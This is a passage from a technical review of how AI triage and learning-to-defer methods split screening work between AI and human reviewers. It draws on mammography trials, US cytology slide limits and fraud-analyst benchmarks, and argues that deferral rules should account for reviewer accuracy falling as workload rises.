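| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
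|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent.

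The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI-supported group, although random assignment should give both groups roughly the same number. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, which is 338 out of about 420 with AI and 262 out of about 355 without. Some of the additional cancers were probably slow-growing ones that nobody had yet noticed in the control group, and some might never have caused harm. If the AI-supported group had also had 355 cancers, with the same 82 or so interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77 percent.

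### Several changes at once

AI-supported reading differed from standard reading in the number of readings, the mix of cases on each list, the visible score and the marks on the images. The trial tested these differences together, so its results can't show how much each one contributed.

Radiologists had separate worklists for single and double reading, and the change in the mix of examinations was very large. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023) how many cancers the radiologists found at each risk level among the first 80,000 women.

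| Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 7 | One | 0.2 |
| Scores 8 and 9 | One | 4.7 |
| Score 10 | Two | 72.3 |
| Control group, no score | Two | 5.1 |

About one examination in 14 on the double-reading list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 1,000 on the single-reading list. If the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm are each the same on both lists, the formula for the best decision threshold implies that a radiologist should require about 80 times as much evidence of cancer on the single-reading list.

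The researchers showed radiologists the scores in the hope that they would adjust in this way, with fewer false alarms among low-risk examinations and fewer misses among high-risk ones. The total number of false alarms hardly changed, which could mean that a fall on one list offset a rise on the other, or that radiologists didn't adjust much. The software never scored the control group's examinations, so the published results don't show how radiologists treated similar examinations with and without a visible score. Scoring the control images now would allow that comparison.

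In Denmark's breast screening programme, AI reduced the reading workload by a third. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. The comparison was not randomised, and it involved several changes at once.

The AI's help is a more likely explanation for the gain in MASAI than a lighter workload. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. If fewer readings overall left them fresher, both groups of women would have benefited, so the effect would not appear in a comparison between the groups.

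Session lengths could still have differed between the groups. If the die gave each group about half of the sessions, an average AI-supported session had only a little over half as many readings as an average session without AI, so it was shorter or slower. Neither paper reports session lengths or reading times. But in the English study of long sessions, the central estimate was about 8 percent fewer cancers found after 200 readings. Avoiding all of that loss would explain only part of the 29 percent rise in detection in MASAI.

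AI support also seems to raise detection when the workload stays the same. In a Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues, radiologists still read every mammogram twice, but with AI support. They found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each examination, detection was 13.8 percent higher with AI support, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

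To measure the effect of workload, researchers would have to assign radiologists, rather than the women being screened, to groups with longer or shorter lists and the same AI support.

### Sorting the list and removing scans

Radiologists read faster when software has labelled a scan as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Vara's software tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" in the worklist. It showed an alert if a radiologist was about to clear a scan that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the software.

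The radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have made radiologists hurry, but tagged scans are probably also easier to read. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they had no reading times for the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that radiologists using the software found 17.6 percent more cancers than the control group, with a similar recall rate.

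The reading times show why the number of cases is a poor measure of load. On average, a tagged scan took 39 seconds and an untagged one 67, so a tagged scan was about 0.58 times as much work. Tagged scans made up 59 percent of the AI-supported group but only about 46 percent of the reading time:

$$\frac{0.594 \times 39}{0.594 \times 39 + 0.406 \times 67} \approx 0.46.$$

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of leaving the tagged scans unread. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 such scans, but detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and recalls 15 percent lower.

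This calculation relies on the fixed-accuracy assumption because it leaves every decision about the remaining scans unchanged. Removing the tagged scans from a real queue would raise detected cancers from 6.4 to almost 16 per 1,000 scans, and the higher prevalence would probably lead radiologists to flag more of the remaining scans.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish trial that used two strategies in parallel on the examinations of 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, nobody read the low-risk examinations, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy left two-thirds of the examinations unread by radiologists (AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). It reduced the reading workload by 63.6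 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

By these figures, the remaining queue had about 22 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. But the radiologists also had AI support, so the higher prevalence may not explain the gain. A lighter workload can't easily explain it either, because every examination also went through standard double reading, which increased total reading during the trial.

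AI can also give people more to read. In the GEMINI study, the software sent 1,345 examinations, 12.4 percent of the total, for an extra human review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that these reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. About 90 percent of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. Reviewers dismissed more than half of the flagged examinations after looking at the women's earlier images.

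With a stricter setting, the software would have sent 896 examinations for review and still led to 10 of the 11 diagnoses. The other 449 reviews therefore found one cancer. They would take a little over seven hours at a routine pace, and finding a cancer may well justify that time. The study did not measure how much those hours added to the reviewers' load.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 study of Norwegian breast centres, estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve screen reading but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they read screening mammograms quickly and have many other duties. If a deferral policy estimates a radiologist's fatigue only from the cases it sends them, the estimate could therefore be wrong.

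### How the United States counts smear slides

In cervical screening, cytotechnologists examine slides of cells under a microscope. US federal rules allow each of them at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and employers may not treat this number as a target. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on performance, and review it at least every six months. The American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012) pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening.

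Imaging machines changed how much work a slide involves. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, for example, picks out 22 small areas of a slide for a cytotechnologist to examine (CLIAC, a federal advisory committee on laboratories, 2012). The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if nothing there looks abnormal, but otherwise has to examine the whole slide.

At first, each machine had its own daily limit. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, cytotechnologists could read up to 200 slides with the ThinPrep system and 170 with its competitor, FocalPoint. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that laboratories were counting slides in different ways and gave them a common rule. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas, as one if she examines all of it without looking at those areas first, and as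 one and a half if she does both. If $F$, $M$ and $B$ are the numbers of slides of each kind, the limit is

$$0.5F + M + 1.5B \leq 100.$$

In a simple model, the number of slides a cytotechnologist can read in a day depends on how many need a full examination. If a share $q$ of the machine-scanned slides needs one, the average weight of a slide is $0.5 + q$, and the daily maximum is $100/(0.5+q)$. A cytotechnologist could read 200 slides if none needed a full examination, 142 if a fifth did, and 100 if half did.

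An older machine, NeoPath's AutoPap, went further and identified slides that needed no human review. An FDA panel unanimously recommended it for this use, subject to conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. Suppose 20 percent of incoming slides need a full examination, and a machine releases a quarter of all slides, none of which would have needed one. Under the modern counting rule, each incoming slide then adds an average of $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.575$ to the load, down from 0.7. The laboratory could process about 174 incoming slides per cytotechnologist per day instead of 143. Each cytotechnologist would read about 130 of them, and the share of those that needed a full examination would rise from 20 to 27 percent.

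The rule treats both days as equally demanding. It doesn't account for the order of the slides, the hour, or the strain of seeing one difficult slide after another. It also doesn't account for accuracy, so the ninetieth slide counts the same as the tenth. And it may give cytotechnologists a reason not to look beyond the selected areas, because examining a whole slide uses three times as much of the daily limit as examining only those areas.

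### Evidence for the limit and the weights

Gutierrez (2016), then at the FDA, told the same advisory committee in *CYTOLOGY WORKLOAD ISSUES* that the limit of 100 was based on expert opinion. In an eight-hour day, the limit allows 4.8 minutes for a full examination of a slide, 2.4 minutes for the selected areas and 7.2 minutes for both. The manufacturers' original studies recorded how many hours cytotechnologists worked and how many slides they read, but not how long each slide took.

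The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. The median time for a full examination fitted the limit of 100 fairly well. Gutierrez noted that the limit might have to change if regulators used the 75th percentile instead, to suit slower readers. A median is a questionable basis for a safety limit, since half of examinations take longer.

Timing studies can't show when accuracy begins to fall. In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep system read more than 100 slides a day. Levi and colleagues reported a similar result for FocalPoint in 2012. However, reading more slides in a working day of fixed length leaves less time for each one, so higher daily counts combine the effects of haste and fatigue.

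The American Society of Cytopathology recommended a lower average of no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's weights, with regular breaks (CAP Today). With seven hours of reading in an eight-hour shift, this allows six minutes for a full examination. If a fifth of 100 machine-scanned slides need a full examination, the weighted load of all 100 is 70, so the recommendation is closer to the figures in the accuracy studies than it looks.

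The evidence for newer machines is also weak. Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives instructions for a system in which AI selects images of cells for a cytotechnologist to review on a screen. Each case counts as half a slide, so a cytotechnologist may review up to 200 cases a day. In Hologic's study of 12 cytotechnologists, median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and speed had almost no relationship to sensitivity. The fastest reviewer caught 92.3 percent of abnormal cases and correctly cleared 93.8 percent of normal ones. The slowest caught 98.0 percent of abnormal cases but cleared only 72.6 percent of normal ones.

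Hologic compared naturally fast and slow cytotechnologists and concluded that review time did not affect accuracy. That comparison doesn't show what happens when one person has to speed up. The cytotechnologists were not working on the study full time, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on the 200th case of a day. Between 31 and 39 percent of the cases at each laboratory were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, which would tend to make the cytotechnologists more willing to flag a case.

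### A fixed limit or one that adjusts

A legal limit is easy to enforce because inspectors need only count slides, and an employer can't argue that a particular cytotechnologist is still accurate after 120. But under a fixed limit, extra load counts as harmless up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it. If accuracy declines gradually, a policy that adjusts to load could stop adding cases earlier, or keep deferring only the cases where human review is especially valuable.

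US rules already combine the two approaches by requiring supervisors to set personal limits below the legal maximum, but supervisors did not always do this. In 2010 the FDA complained that they were not setting these limits and reminded laboratories that the maximum was not a productivity target.

New York's limit is stricter, normally 80 gynaecological slides a day. Laboratory directors can raise it to 96 for a cytotechnologist with enough experience and documented accuracy. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) to raise the limit to 100 and remove the exception. Laboratories would still have to set each cytotechnologist's personal limit according to performance.

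Frequent adjustment is difficult because evidence about accuracy builds up slowly. New York requires laboratories to re-examine 10 percent of the slides that cytotechnologists call negative. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 70 slides negative each day and 0.5 percent of those are actually abnormal. In six months of 125 working days, her laboratory would re-examine about 875 slides and find about four misses, if the second examination caught them all. In two weeks it would usually find none. A supervisor could easily mistake chance variation for a change in her accuracy, or overlook a real change.

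Gutierrez suggested a system that would adjust faster. Each cytotechnologist would start with standard weights for the different types of review, and the machine would update them from her performance over the previous two to four weeks. The weights represent minutes, which a machine can measure on every slide. But if speed alone determined them, a cytotechnologist who began to rush would get lower weights and therefore more slides. A deferral policy that estimates a reviewer's capacity from her recent pace would also give her more work when she rushed, unless it checked her accuracy too, for example by adding slides with known diagnoses to her queue.

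## Deferral methods that limit workload but hold accuracy fixed

The US slide limit caps how many slides a cytotechnologist can examine in a day, but it doesn't predict how accurate she will be below that cap. Most deferral methods that take workload into account are similar. Some cap the number or share of cases that each reviewer gets. Others model a queue, in which each additional case makes the rest wait. Both approaches can keep a team from getting more work than it can finish, but they assume that the amount of work doesn't affect how well people do it.

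### Simulated analysts with workload limits

To test a deferral method, researchers need to know what every reviewer would decide about every case, and real records rarely include this. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, found only two suitable public datasets, one of 4,374 X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets, so they built a synthetic dataset with a million bank account applications and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts.

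Each analyst has her own formula for making errors. Her chance of rejecting an honest application is

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{honest}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_0 - \alpha\,\frac{w \cdot x + w_M M}{\sqrt{w \cdot w + w_M^2}}\right),$$

where $x$ describes the application and $M$ is a rescaled version of the AI's fraud score. The weights $w$ and $w_M$ determine which features mislead her and how much the score sways her. Her basic error rate depends on $\beta_0$, and $\alpha$ controls how much it varies between applications. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A similar formula gives her chance of accepting a fraud. Neither formula includes the number of applications she has already seen, or what they were like.

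FiFAR divides the applications into batches, each representing a period such as a working day, and limits how many each analyst can review in each batch. Some versions vary these limits between analysts or make half of the team absent.

In batches of 5,000 with every analyst present, each analyst gets 20 applications if a fifth of the batch goes to people, and 50 if half does. With equal limits and random assignment, errors totalled 752 units when analysts had 20 applications each and 750 when they had 50, where a missed fraud counts as one unit and a wrongly rejected application as about 0.05. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The extra reviews achieved almost nothing, probably because they covered applications with lower fraud scores. The simulated analysts are equally accurate at any workload. If their accuracy had fallen even slightly at 50 applications,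 the extra reviews would have done harm.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

DeCCaF, a deferral method that Alves and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides fraud alerts between an AI and a team of analysts with limited workloads. One model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud, and a second estimates the chance that a given analyst would be right about it. The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from ordinary records in which only one person reviewed each alert. In the experiments, it had about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to learn from.

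DeCCaF then allows for the different costs of errors. In the main setting, a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so honest applications get a weight of only 0.057 in training. As a result, the AI treats an alert with a 10 percent chance of fraud as if the chance were 66 percent:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.057 \times 0.90} \approx 0.66.$$

On its own, the AI would reject this application, which is the right decision when a missed fraud is as bad as 17 or 18 false alarms.

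Finally, a solver assigns the whole batch at once. Let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if alert $i$ gets decision $a$, and 0 otherwise. A decision can be an automatic approval, an automatic rejection or deferral to a particular analyst. The solver looks for the assignment that gives

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_a \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\, A_{i,a},$$

where each alert gets exactly one decision and each analyst gets the number of alerts that her limit specifies. (The published formula has a minimum here, evidently a misprint.) One weakness is that the sum treats a ten-point gain in the weighted probability as equally valuable on every alert. With these costs, such a gain saves about seven times as much on an alert with a 50 percent chance of fraud as on one with a 2 percent chance.

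Assigning a whole batch of alerts together avoids using up an analyst's capacity on alerts that a colleague could handle. In this invented example, two analysts can each take two of four alerts, and all errors are equally serious. The table shows each analyst's chance of being right.

| Alert | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 65% |

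A greedy method takes the alerts in order and gives each one to the best analyst who still has capacity. Analyst A gets alerts 1 and 2, which leaves alerts 3 and 4 for analyst B, and the team makes an average of 1.00 errors. Whole-batch assignment gives alerts 3 and 4 to A, who is much better at them, and alerts 1 and 2 to B, who is nearly as good as A on those two, and the average falls to 0.47 errors.

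### Benchmark results

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 alerts in the main cost setting, where a missed fraud costs one unit. The alert model raised more alerts in one of the two versions.

| Who decides | Cost with fewer alerts | Cost with more alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the system rejects every alert) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
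| AI alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Team and AI, random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Team and AI, greedy assignment | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Team and AI, DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4 percent across six combinations of cost settings and alert volumes. It was significantly better than the greedy method in five. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment.

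These results don't show how much of the gain comes from assigning the whole batch at once, because the greedy method also used a separate model for each analyst. FiFAR makes a cleaner comparison by using the same estimates of analysts' errors for greedy and whole-batch assignment. For a mixed team, the average cost over 16 settings was 780 with greedy assignment and 778 with whole-batch assignment. Random assignment did better than both, at 755. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors well. For a team of analysts who relied heavily on the AI's score and were probably easier to predict, whole-batch assignment reduced the average cost from 888 to 796, compared with 815 for random assignment.

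If thousands of decisions are too few to learn which analyst errs on which application, they may also be too few to learn how each analyst responds to load. A decline in accuracy shared by the whole team would be easier to estimate, because all the analysts' decisions could be pooled.

### Where DeCCaF fixes accuracy

DeCCaF calculates every analyst's chance of being right on every alert before it assigns any alerts. The model of analysts' accuracy can take extra inputs, such as the AI's score, so a designer could add the number of alerts an analyst gets that day. But that number isn't known until the solver assigns the alerts. The solver would have to work out workload and accuracy together, which is harder than the problem DeCCaF solves.

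In the experiments, each analyst must take exactly the number of alerts set for her, on average a tenth of the total, and the AI takes the remaining tenth. Because these numbers are fixed, a loss of accuracy that affected all of an analyst's alerts equally would raise costs without changing the best assignment.

Changes in the mix of alerts could do more damage to DeCCaF, which learns from a period when analysts got alerts at random but then sends each of them a different selection. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst may get the hardest alerts, which would make her record look worse than it should. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random alerts, to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the system. These alerts could also show whether an analyst has changed her decision threshold because her new queue contains more or fewer frauds.

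### Controlling shares of the work

Other methods limit each person's share of the cases. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, constrain how the work is divided between the AI and each expert. Organisations set these limits during training, according to AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*. DeCCaF applies its limits only when a batch arrives, so it can adjust if an analyst is off sick. Alves and colleagues train the AI on all alerts, including those that would normally go to people, because an AI that had specialised in the rest would do badly if it had to take over from absent analysts.

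Researchers give fatigue as one reason for these limits. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes workload control as a way to avoid mistakes from fatigue and overwork, and cites the method of Nguyen and colleagues as an example. But a constraint on reviewers' shares of cases gives the system no estimate of how many mistakes a lighter workload would prevent, and it doesn't limit the number of cases they review on a busy day.

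*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) controls coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone. The AI can also pass a case to an expert or combine its prediction with an expert's. The paper reports accuracy as coverage goes from 0 to 100 percent. The experts' labels come from existing datasets, so an expert gives the same answer about an image whether the system sends her every image or one in ten. Those labels reflect whatever workload the experts had when they made them. If experts become less accurate as their workload rises, the reported accuracy can be correct for at most a narrow range of coverage.

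### Posts waiting for a moderator

Lykouris and Weng represent reviewer capacity as a queue. When a post arrives on their model platform, an algorithm immediately decides whether to leave it up and whether to send it to reviewers. The algorithm's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, so mistakes last longer when the queue is long.

Write $r_k$ for the expected harm per period from the algorithm's decision on a post of type $k$, $\ell_k$ for the number of periods in which people view such a post, and $Q_k$ for the number of posts of that type already waiting. The policy sends a new post for review if

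$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \;\geq\; Q_k.$$

The left side is the harm a review might prevent, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that makes it comparable with congestion. The queue length on the right represents the delay the post would impose on other posts.

One of the simulations has two types of post, both with a lifetime of 500 periods. About 16 percent of type 1 posts are harmful, so the algorithm is usually right to leave them up. About 54 percent of type 2 posts are harmful, so whether the algorithm leaves them up or removes them, it is wrong about half the time. With the standard value of $\beta$, the formula admits a type 1 post only if at most one is waiting, and a type 2 post only if at most five are.

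On average, 0.6 posts arrive per period, while reviewers can finish 0.45 when fully staffed and 0.1 when short-staffed. Lykouris and Weng compared the policy with an idealised benchmark with the same capacity limits. The policy's losses stayed close to the benchmark's, while policies that did not account for the queue did much worse. One of those policies used the arrival rates and staffing levels but did not adjust to the number of posts waiting.

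Reviewers' decisions also provide training labels for the algorithm, and congestion can delay or prevent those labels. In one example, text posts fill the queue before any videos arrive, and reviewers always take the next post from whichever type has more posts waiting. They never get to a video, so the algorithm leaves every video up, although 95 percent of them are harmful. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one priority place for a post whose label would help the algorithm learn.

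Reviewers in this model always discover how harmful a post really is. The length of the queue affects only when they find out.

### A price on congestion

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, calculate what each extra case costs the rest of the queue. Their system also has to cope with periods when the AI becomes less reliable. Let $s$ be the AI's risk score for a case, $q$ the number of cases already with reviewers and $\theta$ the AI's current reliability. The best policy defers the case if

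$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \;\geq\; c_h + \big[V(q+1,\theta) - V(q,\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI decide. On the right, $c_h$ is the direct cost of a review, and $V$ is the expected future cost of running the system. The difference in brackets is how much one more case in the queue adds to that future cost.

In Wang and Rachev's simulation, $c_{\text{auto}}$ is $50s^2$ in normal times and $c_h$ is 2. At a congestion price of zero, the system should defer every case with a score above 0.2. At a price of 10, the threshold rises to 0.49. If the AI then becomes less reliable and $c_{\text{auto}}$ doubles, the threshold at the same price falls to 0.35. Wang and Rachev also show that if cases too risky to automate arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no policy can keep both the queue and the errors under control.

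The simulation is weak evidence for how much a moving threshold reduces cost. Ten cases arrive per minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 per minute. The best policy had an average cost of 26.05, compared with 27.00 for a policy that responded only to the queue and 58.37 for a fixed threshold. But the fixed threshold hardly used the reviewers, leaving an average of only 0.22 cases with them. If these are costs per minute, the paper's cost functions and a standard queueing formula give a cost of about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3, which is lower than all three. The argument for raising the threshold as the queue grows doesn't depend on the simulation.

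The price of congestion has the same form as the marginal load cost, because both measure how one more case affects the others. In Wang and Rachev's model the only harm is delay, because they assume human service quality is "perfect and constant". They suggest that future models let reviewers' speed or accuracy fall as the backlog grows. If accuracy fell, deferring too much would cause errors as well as delays.

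### Waiting times under AI triage

In many radiology departments, AI changes the order of the worklist without removing any scans. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues model who waits less and who waits longer as a result.

In the simplest version of the model, if one radiologist takes an average of 30 minutes per scan and is busy 80 percent of the time, patients wait an average of 120 minutes. If software moves a fifth of the scans to the front, and the radiologist always finishes the current scan first, patients with flagged scans wait about 29 minutes and the others about 143. The average over all patients is still 120 minutes.

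This can harm patients with urgent conditions that the software doesn't look for. In one simulated department, AI flags blocked brain arteries and subdural bleeding. No AI flags subarachnoid bleeding, although the simulation ranks it as more urgent than subdural bleeding. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait considerably longer than they would without AI.

Triage also changes which scans the radiologist reads together. Mastrianni and colleagues assume that 12.5 percent of the scans checked by the artery software show a blockage. With the average sensitivity and specificity of such software, about 61 percent of flagged scans would show one, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. If radiologists, like people in experiments, miss rare targets more often than common ones, they will be more likely to miss a blocked artery in an unflagged scan.

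The model can't count such misses because it includes the software's accuracy but not the radiologist's. It also assumes that AI leaves reading times unchanged. In the version where an urgent scan interrupts the radiologist, she later resumes the earlier scan without losing time.

### What a cap achieves if accuracy falls with load

A workload cap can help a lot when accuracy falls with load, even if the method that applies it assumes that accuracy is fixed. In this invented example, an analyst's accuracy starts at 90 percent and falls by 0.2 percentage points for each alert she gets that day. The AI would be right 50.4 percent of the time on the hardest alert, 50.8 percent on the next hardest, and so on. The system always defers the hardest alerts. The last two columns show how many more correct decisions the system makes each day than the AI would make alone.

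| Alerts deferred per day | Analyst's accuracy | Actual gain | Predicted gain if accuracy stayed at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 82% | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 80% | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| 60 | 78% | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 90 | 72% | 3.4 | 16.0 |

A designer who measured the analyst's accuracy on days with 20 alerts, and assumed it would stay the same at any workload, would want to defer 90 alerts. This would achieve only about a third of the gain from deferring 50. No single cap would be best every day if the alerts or the staff varied, but in this example any cap between 40 and 60 would achieve at least 95 percent of the gain from deferring 50.

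DeCCaF would apply whatever cap a manager chose, but it would estimate that every increase up to 90 improves the results, so a cap of 50 would seem to sacrifice accuracy for the sake of the staff. To find a good cap, she would need to vary the number of alerts at random and measure how analysts' accuracy changes.

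## What the best deferral rule is when load changes accuracy

Suppose a manager has run this experiment and knows how analysts' accuracy falls as they get more alerts. A better deferral rule must also include how much each extra alert lowers accuracy on the others, which the standard rule leaves out even when it uses the new figures.

### Effort as part of human accuracy

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, took a step in this direction by making human error depend on the effort people spend on a case. Let $g(x)$ be the algorithm's error on case $x$, and $f(x,k)$ the human error after $k$ units of effort. People have $B$ units of effort in total. The problem is to divide the cases into a set $S$ for the algorithm and a set $T$ for people, and to share out the effort, so as to achieve

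$$\min_{S,\,T,\,k}\; \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \leq B.$$

Automating a case now has a second benefit, because it frees effort for the cases that people still decide. If people could spend $c$ units of effort on each case without automation, and they now decide only a share $\beta$ of the cases, they can spend $c/\beta$ units on each. The algorithm should take the cases with the highest values of $f(x, c/\beta) - g(x)$, where it improves most on people.

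Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose eye damage from diabetes. Doctors were wrong about roughly 5.5 percent of the images and the algorithm about 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error to roughly 3.5 percent. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 percent of the images, but doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on about 5 percent. The error fell much further when the researchers sorted the images by the true difference in error rates instead of the predicted difference, so better predictions of who will be wrong could prevent many errors.

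In this experiment, more effort meant more doctors per image. If three doctors are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 97 percent of the time, even if none of them is fresher or spends longer on the image. The doctors had graded the images beforehand, so their accuracy couldn't change with how many images the algorithm took. The result supports using spare capacity for second opinions, but it isn't evidence that a lighter workload makes a doctor more accurate.

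### The cost of one more case

Raghu and colleagues don't derive a rule for a reviewer whose accuracy falls as her queue grows, but one follows from counting correct decisions before and after an extra deferral. Suppose a policy has already deferred a set $T$ of $n$ cases. Let $a(x)$ be the AI's chance of being right on case $x$, and $h(x,n)$ the reviewer's chance when she has $n$ cases. Deferring another case $z$ changes the expected number of correct decisions by

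$$\underbrace{h(z,n+1) - a(z)}_{\text{advantage on the new case}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{x \in T} \big[h(x,n) - h(x,n+1)\big]}_{\text{marginal load cost}}.$$

The policy should defer the case only if the reviewer's advantage on it exceeds the total loss in accuracy that the added load causes on her other cases. When her accuracy doesn't depend on load, that loss is zero and the standard rule is correct.

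Lykouris and Weng proved that, in their model, ignoring how deferring one post delays others can greatly increase losses. In the worst case, the excess loss of a policy that defers every post, or none, grows in proportion to how long posts stay visible. With their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time.

If the harm comes from haste, we can estimate how many errors a new case causes among the others. Suppose a reviewer divides a fixed working day evenly among her cases and spends $k$ minutes on each. A new case takes about $k$ minutes from the others in total, so it adds to them roughly $k$ times the errors that one more minute on a case would prevent. If reviews last six minutes and an extra minute would raise accuracy by one percentage point, deferring the new case reduces total errors only if the reviewer is more than six points more accurate on it than the system. The harm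 could be much larger. In the laboratory, doubling radiologists' reading speed added about 17 major misses per 100 scans. If misses rise in a straight line as reading time falls, each scan added to a fixed working day would cause about a third of a major miss among the other scans.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 cases arrive in a day and are ranked from the hardest for the AI to the easiest. The AI's accuracy on case $i$ is $0.60 + 0.0004i$, so it would get about 800 cases right by itself. If $n$ cases are deferred, the reviewer's accuracy is $0.95 - 0.0005n$ on every one of them, so each additional case lowers her accuracy on all of them by 0.05 percentage points.

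| Where the policy stops deferring | Cases deferred | Reviewer's accuracy | Correct decisions compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI matches a fresh reviewer | 875 | 51% | 230 fewer |
| Where the AI matches the reviewer at her actual load | 389 | 76% | 30 more |
| Where the reviewer's advantage equals the marginal load cost | 250 | 82.5% | 44 more |

The first policy applies the standard rule using the reviewer's accuracy when she is fresh. It gives her so many cases that she is less accurate than the AI would be on even the hardest one. The second policy uses her true accuracy but still defers too many cases. At the best number, 250, she is right 82.5 percent of the time, and the AI would be right about the last deferred case 70 percent of the time. Her 12.5-point advantage on that case equals the total loss from adding it, because it lowers her accuracy by 0.05 points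 on each of the 250 cases. The AI should keep the next hundred or so cases, even though the reviewer would be more likely to get any one of them right.

A manager would not find the best number of cases to defer by repeatedly measuring the reviewer's accuracy. After a day with 875 deferred cases, she would find the reviewer was right only 51 percent of the time and stop deferring. A small test sample would then show an accuracy of nearly 95 percent, and she would go back to deferring 875. If she adjusted more gradually, she could settle at 389, where the standard rule is consistent with her measurements, but the system would still get about 14 fewer cases right than it would at the best number.

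But if accuracy falls by only 0.002 percentage points per case, which is close to the estimate from neuroradiology shifts, modelling load is hardly worth the effort. The fixed rule still defers 875 cases and gains 138 correct decisions, while the best policy defers 795 and gains 139.

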